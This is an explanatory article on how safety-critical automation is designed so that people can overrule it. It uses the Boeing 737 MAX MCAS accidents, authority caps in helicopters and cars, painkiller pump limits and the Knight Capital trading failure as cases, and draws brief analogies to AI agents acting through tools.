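# Bounded authority and guaranteed override in safety-critical automation

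## What it means for a person to be able to overrule a machine

Bounded authority and guaranteed override are two linked principles in the design of automatic systems that can cause serious harm when they go wrong. Bounded authority limits how much a system can do to the thing it controls, and guaranteed override ensures that a person who disagrees with the system can prevail over it. Aircraft and car makers, railways, nuclear operators and stock exchanges all apply some form of both, often because an accident exposed a weakness in an earlier design. The same questions about limits and override now arise for AI agents, which are language-model systems that act through tools, accounts or machines over many steps.

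### The control loop

Most automatic control follows a loop. A sensor measures something, and the logic, today nearly always software, compares the measurement with a target and works out a command. An actuator carries out the command by moving a valve, a motor or a control surface, which changes what the sensor measures. The operator is the person outside this loop who sets the target, watches the result and can step in.

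In a car with cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed, a sensor measures how fast the wheels turn, and a computer compares the two. An actuator then opens the throttle if the car is too slow or closes it if the car is too fast. If a faulty sensor reads low, the computer will accelerate the car past the chosen speed. Nothing inside the control loop will reveal the mistake, because everything downstream of the sensor is working correctly, but the driver can notice it by looking out of the window. An AI agent has a similar structure. Its sensor is the files and messages it reads, its logic is a language model, and its actuators are its tools.

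*Authority* is how far and how fast an automatic system can move the thing it controls. Simple cruise control has authority over the throttle but not the steering. An *override* is a human action that opposes or changes what an automatic system is doing without first switching it off. A driver overrides cruise control by pressing the accelerator to overtake, and the system then returns the car to the set speed. *Disengagement* is switching the system off, by hand or automatically, as when the driver touches the brake pedal. A *safe state* is a condition people can put a system into and leave it in without causing harm.

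Disengaging a machine's automation does not necessarily put the machine in a safe state. For a lathe, cutting the power may be enough. A car whose driver has just cancelled the cruise control is still travelling at motorway speed and needs a driver until it has stopped away from traffic. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so whoever switches off its automation must be able to fly it immediately, in whatever condition the automation left it.

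### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, and beyond a certain value the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS was meant to give the aircraft consistent handling in unusual flight conditions. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail that balances the aircraft in pitch. It worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and on each flight it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

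*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read far too high on Lion Air flight 610 out of Jakarta. MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim function, moved the stabilizer nose-down. The captain moved it back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, and a few seconds later MCAS moved it down again. This went on for several minutes, until the crew's corrections fell short and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after it left Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died.

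Investigators disagreed about how much the automation was to blame. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the most probable cause. Their American and French counterparts took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The Indonesian investigators, in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), faulted the design and many other things, including a sensor that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated, an incomplete report from the previous crew and poor coordination in the cockpit. The best evidence for blaming the pilots is that the previous crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. It was therefore possible to defeat MCAS, but the design gave no assurance that an ordinary crew would manage it. The word "guaranteed" refers to that assurance.

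### Five conditions for a guaranteed override

An override is guaranteed if, under every failure on a stated list, the person can prevail by opposing the machine or, if necessary, disengaging it. The 737 MAX accidents suggest five conditions for this. The machine's action must be small enough to counter, that action must not accumulate, the machine's inputs must be checked, the person must have a direct way to defeat the machine, and the person must have enough time to use it. Boeing's later redesign of MCAS addressed the first three.

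Pilots of a 737 can raise the nose by pulling back on the control column, which moves smaller surfaces called elevators, or by trimming the stabilizer. Boeing reasoned that the column alone would hold the aircraft against a mistaken MCAS command. This is the right kind of argument, since it compares the worst the machine can do with what a person can do in response, but Boeing carried it out badly. KNKT found that during development the company's engineers had increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, but their simulator trials of a fault had reproduced only the smaller movement. Near the end of the Lion Air flight, the first officer was pulling very hard on the column and the aircraft was still descending. A person can overrule a machine only if its authority is small enough to counter with the strength and control travel that person has left.

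Limiting each action does not limit their total effect. Suppose that each activation moves the stabilizer nose-down by *d*, and that the pilot's correction reverses *c* of that movement. After *n* activations the stabilizer is *n*(*d* − *c*) away from where it should be, and the pilot loses control once that distance exceeds *M*, the most that the control column can counteract. (The real movements varied with speed and angle of attack, but the same kind of arithmetic applies.) The Lion Air captain kept *c* close to *d* and held his altitude. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the uncorrected movement built up quickly.

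Using the override kept this cycle going. Each time a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS reset, and after a short delay it acted again if the sensor still read high. KNKT observed that a crew could have stopped the resets by leaving the switches alone, but a pilot whose aircraft is pitching down would naturally use them. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation before the aircraft entered service. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a review for the US aviation regulator, they judged it no worse than a single activation because they expected pilots to trim out the whole movement every time, so that *c* would always equal *d*.

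None of this would have begun if the software had compared the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which disagreed throughout the Lion Air flight. Checking inputs also matters because a false measurement can mislead the operator as well as the machine. The bad reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. Boeing had intended every aircraft to show a message when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not selected. The crew therefore had to judge whether the automation was wrong while their instruments contradicted one another, and without the one message that would have identified the source of the problem.

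A direct override works when the operator uses it and leaves the operator able to carry on. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any electric nose-down movement of the stabilizer. On the MAX, Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, so when both Lion Air crews responded first by pulling back, the nose-down movement did not stop. Two cutout switches beside the thrust levers did stop it, but they also removed the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

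The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still out of trim. According to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the captain then asked the first officer to try the manual wheel, but it took too much force to turn. The flight data suggest that the crew then restored electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On earlier 737s, pilots could shut off the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim. The FAA's reviewers considered this difference and decided that the MAX did not need separate switches, because the existing emergency procedure was sufficient with MCAS redesigned and would not use them. Their judgement is reasonable for the redesigned aircraft, but it does not justify the original design, in which shutting off the automatic trim also disabled the electric trim that the pilots most needed to recover.

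The fifth condition is time, and a person can react quickly before understanding the problem. KNKT found that on both Lion Air flights the captain pulled back on the column within a few seconds of the first MCAS activation, about as fast as Boeing had assumed. But the pilots were responding to a heavy control column and had not yet identified a fault in the trim. Their manuals contained no information about MCAS. The crew that landed safely needed minutes to work out what was happening. On the accident flight, the first officer spent much of the time on a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the captain, busy correcting the trim, never told him how much correction the aircraft needed.

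The time available to override the automation depends on the other conditions. If each cycle of activation and correction lasts *t* seconds, the crew has roughly *tM*/(*d* − *c*) seconds before the column can no longer hold the aircraft. Weaker commands or longer intervals between them give the crew more time, and a rule against repetition can remove the deadline. Similarly, cruise control that opens the throttle gently gives an inattentive driver more time to react. Designers may be able to make a fault develop more slowly even when they cannot help people diagnose it faster.

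### Guaranteed against which failures

No override works against every conceivable failure. If a faulty speed sensor misleads the cruise control, the driver can override it by pressing the brake pedal, which switches cruise control off. If the throttle has jammed open, switching cruise control off does not close it, and the driver needs some other remedy. Whether the driver can override the system therefore depends on which part has failed. A useful guarantee must specify which parts may fail and how many may fail together. It must also state what the designers expect the operator to know and do, how quickly, and amid what distractions.

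Boeing's engineers assumed, as was common in the industry, that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, oppose it with the normal controls, trim away the remaining force and, if the movement persisted, follow a memorised procedure. The company then tested the hazard in a simulator. The NTSB found that Boeing had moved the stabilizer directly, as a faulty MCAS would, without simulating the false sensor reading behind it. The pilots therefore faced a moving stabilizer but none of the alarms that came with it on the accident flights. The trials supported a guarantee against one isolated activation, met by a crew with little else to attend to. That guarantee did not cover what the accident crews faced, which was repeated activations among several simultaneous warnings.

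Designers can lengthen the list of failures that a system is designed to handle. Comparing two sensors reveals when one has failed, though it may miss a case where ice has affected both in the same way. A third sensor of a different type would help with that, but it would add weight, maintenance and another part that can fail. The list has to end somewhere, and operators and regulators can judge whether it ends in a sensible place only if the designers have written it down.

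### Protections that prevail over the operator

Engineers design some protections so that people cannot override them. A train protection system may brake a train that has passed a red signal whatever the driver does, and a reactor's shutdown system can act without the operators' approval. When deciding whether to allow an override, designers weigh how often the machine will act wrongly, and the harm if nobody can stop it, against how often people will wrongly override it, and the harm that would cause.

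Boeing disabled the control column's ability to interrupt the trim during MCAS activation because MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back. This makes sense near a real stall, when continuing to pull back is dangerous. When the sensor reading was false, however, the pilot was right to resist MCAS, but the software relied on that one sensor and could not distinguish the two situations.

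## Limits on how much the automation can do

An authority cap is a limit on what an automatic system can do, set so that a person can still counter the worst command the system can give. Designers can cap the size of each command, how fast the system carries it out, or the final position that all its commands together can reach. For an aircraft's stabilizer, these caps would be a maximum number of degrees per command, per second, and from trim, the position in which the aircraft holds its pitch with no force on the control column.

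A cap on the size of each action makes any single mistake smaller, and a cap on rate gives the person longer to respond, but only a cap on final position bounds the total. MCAS on the original 737 MAX had limits on size and rate but none on final position. Similarly, a bank card with a limit on each purchase but no monthly limit doesn't bound total spending, whether a person or an AI agent is using it.

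### How MCAS's authority grew

The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS* cites two people involved in the early design who said the goal was to give MCAS as little authority as possible. Boeing initially limited each command to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, about a seventh of the 4.2 degrees nose-down that KNKT reported was physically possible. At that stage Boeing intended MCAS only for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly.

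In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS. The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the accidents, found that test pilots had disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing therefore let MCAS act at those speeds too. It also raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, because slower air exerts less force on the stabilizer, which then has to move further to have the same effect.

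The new limit was about 60% of the nose-down range. KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations would reach the physical maximum; at 0.6 degrees, it would have taken seven. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, described the change as going from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" (JATR, 2019).

The larger command also took longer to finish. FAA (2020), the agency's summary of its review of the aircraft, gives MCAS's rate as 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, a 0.6-degree command lasts just over two seconds and a 2.5-degree command just over nine. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The original command would have ended before a pilot who took three seconds responded. The later command would have moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees by then and could continue to 2.5 degrees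 if the pilot only pulled on the column, because that did not stop it.

Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS during flight tests. KNKT agreed that Boeing had briefed the FAA's flight-test staff, but found that Boeing had not updated the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. Those specialists were best placed to ask whether a pilot could still counter the larger command.

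### From a cap on each command to a cap on the total

The FAA listed MCAS's trim authority as Safety Issue #3 among the faults that Boeing had to correct. In the original design, each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so uncorrected movements added up. AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed* quotes Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, as saying that nobody should have agreed to give MCAS "unlimited authority". "Unlimited" is accurate only for a series of commands, because each single command had a limit.

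The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the MCAS redesign compulsory. After any MCAS command, the stabilizer must be in a position that lets the crew control pitch with the column alone, without using the electric trim switches, the manual wheel or the cutout switches.

To enforce this, the software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates and compares its current position with that reference. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software disables MCAS and the related speed trim function for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light, without any action by the crew. The software takes a new reference after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle of attack that triggers MCAS. The FAA does not expect the limit to be needed, because a separate change to the reset logic stops MCAS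 from acting repeatedly on the same high angle-of-attack reading.

Boeing kept the 2.5-degree maximum for a single activation. The FAA tested one false activation caused by both angle-of-attack sensors failing in the same way, and found that pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was therefore not enough by itself to make the aircraft uncontrollable for a pilot who started in trim. The movement accumulated over repeated activations made it uncontrollable, although larger steps made that movement accumulate sooner.

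The new limit's protection appears to depend on the aircraft being near trim when the software first activates, because the software measures from the stabilizer's position at that point. If the stabilizer were already well nose-down, the same further movement would leave the pilot with less elevator in reserve.

A limit written in software also fails if the computer running it fails. While reviewing the redesign, Boeing and the FAA found a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabilizer and would require the crew to act promptly. In response, Boeing had each of the aircraft's two flight control computers check the other's trim commands against its own calculation. Once their disagreement totals one second, the checking computer blocks the other's commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer would move about 0.3 degrees in that second.

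### The authority inequality

The principle behind Safety Issue #3 can be written as an inequality:

*W* + *s* ≤ *M*

Here *W* is the furthest that the automation can move the stabilizer from trim under any sequence of commands that the listed failures could produce. As before, *M* is the most that a pilot can counter, here with ordinary strength and the remaining control travel. The margin *s* leaves the pilot enough control to turn, climb or respond to a gust, beyond what is needed to hold the aircraft level. Both *W* and *M* vary with speed, so the inequality has to hold at every speed at which the system can act.

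The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the column can counter 3.5 degrees of stabilizer movement and the designers want a margin of 0.5 degrees, so *W* must not exceed 3 degrees. Each false activation moves the stabilizer 2 degrees nose-down, and the pilot then trims back only 1 degree. System A limits each command to 2 degrees. System B has the same limit and also stops the stabilizer 3 degrees from trim.

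| Activation | System A: after the command | System A: after the pilot's correction | System B: after the command | System B: after the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2° | 1° | 2° | 1° |
| 2 | 3° | 2° | 3° | 2° |
| 3 | 4° (control lost) | – | 3° | 2° |
| 4 | – | – | 3° | 2° |

The pilot of System A loses control on the third activation. The pilot of System B has a tiring flight but can hold the aircraft indefinitely, as far as the stabilizer is concerned. Making System A's commands smaller would delay the loss of control without preventing it, because nothing short of the mechanical stop limits the total. (The redesigned MCAS is stricter than System B, since it shuts itself off at the limit.)

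Slowing System A down would give the pilot more time between rows, but it would not change the table either. A cap on rate can satisfy the inequality by itself only if the designers can count on someone to stop the movement within a known time. *W* is then the rate multiplied by that time. At 0.25 degrees per second, for example, the pilot would have 12 seconds before the stabilizer had moved 3 degrees. A cap on position, by contrast, holds even if people react slowly.

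### How much strength a designer may assume

US certification rules for large aircraft limit the force a pilot may have to apply to a conventional control wheel in pitch, so that ordinary strength is enough. Under section 25.143(d) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), the short-term limit is 75 pounds with two hands or 50 pounds with one, and the limit for prolonged use is 10 pounds. A pilot may manage a 75-pound pull for a few moments but cannot keep it up while reading a checklist. The force recorded near the end of the Lion Air flight was 103 pounds, well above the short-term limit.

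The rules have no such figure for the manual trim wheel, which the crew needed once they had used the cutout switches. The FAA's advisory board learned from Boeing that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational flight conditions. The only applicable standard was a general requirement that controlling the aircraft must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The FAA required Boeing to analyse and test the forces, including by measuring how hard pilots could push on a mock-up of the wheels, and accepted the results. This is a reasonable way to find *M* when no rule specifies it, but it leaves regulators to decide how strong an ordinary pilot is.

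Two other sections determine which failures the pilot must be able to survive. In the version that applied to the 737 MAX, section 25.671(c) required an aircraft to be capable of continued safe flight and landing, again without exceptional skill or strength, after any single failure in its flight controls other than a jam, which the rule treated separately. Probable malfunctions had to have only minor effects, and the pilot had to be able to counteract them readily.

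Section 25.672 applied similar requirements to automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, such as MCAS. The pilot had to be able to counter a failure initially, either by switching the system off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. The aircraft also had to remain safely controllable after a single failure, even at the permitted speed or altitude where that failure was most dangerous. For the inequality, the rules required designers to calculate *W* from the worst single failure and *M* from an ordinary pilot.

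The Senate Commerce Committee's unsigned analysis, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, concludes that the original MCAS broke both rules because the failure of one sensor led to unsafe flight. The FAA did not describe it that way in its own findings. KNKT took a middle position, finding that the accidents showed crews needed skills beyond what the designers had expected, but that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidance.

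Section 25.672 leaves some room to defend the design, because it accepts switching a system off as a remedy and the cutout switches did switch MCAS off. But that defence was not part of Boeing's analysis, which treated the cutout switches as available but unnecessary. Activations that were only partly corrected proved this analysis wrong. A single failed sensor could cause all of them, so they fell within the single-failure rule.

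### Limited authority in helicopters

Helicopters use an older method of capping the automation's authority. Many are unstable without constant small corrections, so designers add a stability augmentation system that senses unwanted rotation and opposes it. The system commonly acts through short actuators in the linkage between the pilot's stick and the rotor. They lengthen or shorten the linkage slightly without moving the stick. Designers usually limit them to around a tenth of the full control range in each direction. In the US Army's UH-60 Black Hawk, two such systems work together, each limited to about 5% of the range.

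If an actuator fails by driving to the end of its travel, the helicopter lurches, and the pilot cancels the lurch by moving the stick slightly the other way. The actuator cannot go any further, however long the fault lasts or however often the computer repeats the command. The length of the part sets this limit, so it still holds after a software error that would disable a limit written in code. The limited travel also makes it safe for the actuators to move fast, as they must to steady the aircraft.

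The disadvantage of this limit is that the actuator can reach its stop even when the system is working properly. In a strong gust or an abrupt manoeuvre, it may then give no further help in that direction, just when the pilot most wants it. Designers often add a slower trim actuator with much greater range, which takes over steady corrections so that the fast actuator can return to the middle of its travel. The trim actuator moves the stick itself, so the pilot can feel it and push against it. It is therefore given more authority than the fast actuator, which acts too quickly for a person to follow.

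### Limits for lane keeping and cruise control

Car regulators cap the force of automation used by drivers who have had no special training. UN Regulation No. 79, the international rule on steering equipment, requires that a driver be able to override a lane-keeping system with no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. This limits how hard the system can resist the driver, whereas an autopilot's force threshold is the force at which the automation gives way or disengages.

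The regulation also limits the sideways acceleration that the steering can cause. In passenger cars, lane keeping may be designed for at most 3 metres per second squared, with a small tolerance, and the acceleration may increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. ISO 11270, an international standard for lane-keeping assistance, has similar limits. Limiting acceleration makes more sense than limiting the angle of the wheels, because an angle that is harmless at car-park speed could send a car off the road at motorway speed.

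These caps ensure that the driver can overpower the automation, but not that the driver will do so in time. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has about 0.85 metres on each side. If its steering wrongly pulled to one side as hard as the basic limits permit, the car would cross the lane line in roughly one second. A driver with both hands on the wheel could probably resist by then, but one who had let go might not.

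Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and ISO 15622 limits how hard it may brake. Above 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the system may slow the car by no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, averaged over two seconds. The limit rises at lower speeds, reaching 5 metres per second squared when the car is travelling below 5 metres per second (18 km/h). A car braking hard on a dry road can slow by 8 metres per second squared or more. At high speed, the cap leaves over half the car's braking ability to the driver and gives the traffic behind a chance to react if the system brakes for no reason.

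### When a capped system is too weak

An authority cap can stop a system from doing its job. On the 737 MAX, 0.6 degrees of MCAS authority was not enough to correct the handling at low speed, so Boeing had a sound reason to raise the limit, even though it tested the consequences badly. Boeing had a less powerful version in service on the KC-46, a military tanker based on the 767. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version had only limited power to lower the nose and acted once per activation. But the tanker is a different aircraft, so this does not prove that a weaker MCAS would have worked on the MAX.

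Some people who commented on the FAA's directive made a similar objection to the redesign. They worried that MCAS would be unavailable when a pilot needed it a second time, or would move the stabilizer too slowly if the nose rose quickly. The FAA replied that MCAS becomes available again once the angle of attack has fallen, and that tests in various conditions had shown it moves the stabilizer fast enough. The FAA gave no figures in its reply about speed, so outsiders cannot judge the margin.

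The FAA's better argument was that the MAX can fly and land safely with MCAS switched off. Without it, the column feels lighter at high angles of attack than the rules allow, but the pilot can still lower the nose by pushing forward. When people can manage without a function, designers can limit it tightly and let it shut down at the first sign of a fault. If an aircraft could not fly safely without the function, it would need the function to keep working after a failure, which requires more sensors and computers rather than a tighter limit.

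Emergency braking is harder to cap because it has to be strong to work. At 90 km/h, a car slowing at 3.5 metres per second squared, the maximum under the cruise control standard, needs about 89 metres to stop. At 8 metres per second squared it needs about 39. If a lorry has stopped 50 metres ahead, only the harder braking will prevent a crash. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, therefore sets a minimum, requiring the system to be able to demand at least 5 metres per second squared.

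Designers of automatic emergency braking restrict when the system may brake rather than how hard. It intervenes only when its sensors indicate that a collision is imminent, and the driver must have a way to interrupt it, such as pressing the accelerator hard. These restrictions do not provide the same protection as an authority cap. If the car brakes sharply for a shadow, the driver can cancel the braking, but the car behind may already have hit them.

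## Limits on repeated activation

An activation limit restricts how many times, or how often, an automatic function may act before a stated condition resets the limit. Designers need one whenever a system can repeat an action faster than a person can undo it. An AI agent that keeps retrying a failed step raises the same problem. The limit's effectiveness depends heavily on the reset condition. On the original 737 MAX, Boeing chose one that pilots met every time they used electric trim to correct the aircraft.

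### How corrections re-armed MCAS

The FAA's review sets out how the original MCAS repeated itself when a false angle-of-attack reading stayed high:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down, for up to about nine seconds.
2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switch, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer nose-up.
3. The pilot released the switch, and the release reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later MCAS gave a new nose-down command, and the sequence began again.

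MCAS reset whenever the pilot used the switch, whether for a brief tap or a complete correction. If the pilot did not use it, a steady false reading produced only one command.

The NTSB counted more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes before the Lion Air crash. The flight recorder's log of the last minute shows the effect of the five-second delay. The first officer had just taken control, and the trim reading was 5.4 units (a lower number means more nose-down).

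| Seconds | Movement of the stabilizer | Trim reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 8 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 15 | MCAS, nose-down for about 3 seconds | – |
| 17 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 19 | First officer, nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 36 | First officer, nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
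| 43 | MCAS, nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

In every row after the first, the new MCAS command came between four and six seconds after the first officer released the switch. Over 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down for about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it back for 8.

On the Ethiopian flight, the crew made two momentary nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact. They reset MCAS but were too short to bring the aircraft back into trim. The NTSB found that another automatic nose-down movement began five seconds after the inputs.

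Boeing expected pilots to respond with nose-up trim. But Boeing's assessment of possible failures covered only a single activation lasting three seconds, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019).

CBS News reported that in 2016 an engineer asked about repeated MCAS activations after watching a pilot struggle for control in a simulator. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing did not investigate such concerns thoroughly enough and did not pass them to the FAA, since no rule specifically required it to. The committee also found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing it could activate repeatedly.

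### The new reset condition

In the redesigned software, MCAS may act once per high-angle event and re-arms only after the angle of attack returns to a low value. The trim switch pauses a command without resetting it. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may continue if the angle is still high and rising, but only within the remaining allowance. If MCAS has used 1 degree of a 2.5-degree allowance when the pilot intervenes, it can add at most 1.5 degrees, however many times the pilot presses the switch. Boeing also removed the five-second wait, which no longer had a purpose.

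According to the FAA, for MCAS to activate, the reading must also rise from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and while the pilot is flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading began before the crew retracted the flaps. A sensor stuck at a high value from that point would no longer trigger MCAS.

MCAS should take account of the trim switch because a pilot who trims during the manoeuvre changes the position to which the stabilizer should return. Once the angle of attack falls, MCAS is supposed to undo its own movement. The redesign updates the reference position when the pilot trims, so MCAS removes only the nose-down movement it has made since the pilot's last input.

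An operator's correction must never reset an automatic function. A correction is often the best available sign that the automation is wrong, yet the original MCAS reset in response to one. A correction can safely pause the function, shut it off or change its target, as long as it does not renew the function's allowance.

Cruise control can resume harmlessly after the driver overrides it because it returns to the same set speed every time, so its actions do not add up as those of the original MCAS did. If the driver brakes, however, it stays off until the driver deliberately switches it back on.

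### Latches, lockouts, totals and counters

A latch keeps a function off after it has acted, until a specified event releases it. In the redesigned MCAS, that event is a low angle-of-attack reading. A latch can fail if its release depends on the same sensor that caused the false activation. Boeing has stated that MCAS "will only activate once in response to erroneous AOA". That is accurate for a steady false reading, but a reading that swung back and forth across the threshold could register as several separate events. In that case, the aircraft needs its other protections, including the limit on total stabilizer movement.

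A lockout interval, which is a minimum time between actions, may achieve little. The original MCAS had a five-second interval after each reset, which limited it to roughly one full command every 15 seconds but did not limit the number of commands.

A cumulative limit adds up everything the function has done, over a fixed period or since some event, and stops the function when the total reaches a set figure. It works for many small actions as well as a few large ones, provided the software counts them all.

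A counter with a human reset allows a set number of attempts and then requires a person to restart the function. Electricity companies use such counters in reclosers, which are automatic switches on overhead power lines. When a branch touches the line, the recloser cuts the current, waits briefly and reconnects it, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. If the fault is still there after typically three or four attempts, the recloser leaves the current off until a worker resets it. The worker can find out what is wrong, but only if they look before they reset. Gas boilers lock out after failed ignition attempts for a similar reason, and a householder who just keeps pressing the reset button defeats the purpose.

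### A worked example: painkiller pumps

A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets a hospital patient press a button to receive a small dose of a painkiller, such as morphine, into a vein. Staff set the size of each dose, a lockout interval and often a limit on the total dose over one or more hours. Here the patient makes the repeated requests and the pump limits them.

Suppose the dose is 1 milligram, the lockout interval is 6 minutes and the limit is 6 milligrams in any 60 minutes. A patient in severe pain presses the button every minute from 9:00. The pump gives doses at 9:00, 9:06, 9:12, 9:18, 9:24 and 9:30, and the presses in between have no effect. It then gives nothing until 10:00, when the first dose is an hour old and no longer counts toward the limit.

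Each setting prevents something the others would allow. Without the lockout interval, the patient would receive all 6 milligrams within five minutes. Without the hourly limit, the patient would receive 10 milligrams in the hour. Pressing the button early neither shortens nor restarts the interval, because the reset condition is elapsed time.

The way the pump measures an hour also matters. If it started a new count at the beginning of each clock hour, a patient who began pressing at 9:24 could receive six doses by 9:54 and another six between 10:00 and 10:30. In the 60 minutes from 9:24, that patient would receive 10 milligrams, as much as with no hourly limit.

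The lockout interval gives each dose time to take effect before the patient can have another. A patient who has had too much usually becomes drowsy and stops pressing the button, but this protection fails if a relative presses it instead. The pump's own limits can fail together because the pump calculates milligrams from the volume it delivers and the concentration that staff have entered. If someone loads a solution of 5 milligrams per millilitre and enters 1, every dose is five times too large, and an hourly limit set at 6 milligrams allows 30.

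An hourly limit suits morphine because the body gradually clears the drug. A stabilizer stays where MCAS leaves it, so a lockout interval only delays the harm. The designers needed a cumulative limit that did not reset with time alone. The redesigned limit resets only after flight conditions in which the aircraft should have returned to trim.

### Knight Capital's missing counter

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, a US broker, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), with which the SEC, the US securities regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

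Knight's automatic order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

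In July 2012 Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer counted the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

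The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Each parent order produced about 19,000 trades on average, but the average trade was only about 100 shares, so no sensible limit on the size of a single order would have caught them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

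Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

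Knight's technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. As with MCAS, the operators' correction led to more unwanted activations, although the cause here was a misdiagnosis rather than the design of a reset.

Knight had already used an activation limit elsewhere. In October 2011 one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight responded partly by changing the desk's system to stop quoting after a single trade. The SEC criticised the firm for not considering whether its other systems needed similar controls.

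### Trading limits and kill functions

US rules already required limits that could have contained the losses. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for a customer or the firm itself. The controls must also be designed to block orders with erroneous prices or sizes, whether one at a time or over a short period, and apparent duplicates. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

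These controls have to work before an order leaves the firm and count orders that are still waiting to trade. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out waiting orders. Suppose a firm has a limit of $2 million and sends 1,000 orders of $10,000 each before any of them trades. A control that counts only completed trades will show a position of zero while the firm is committed to as much as $10 million. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* also concludes from the case that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

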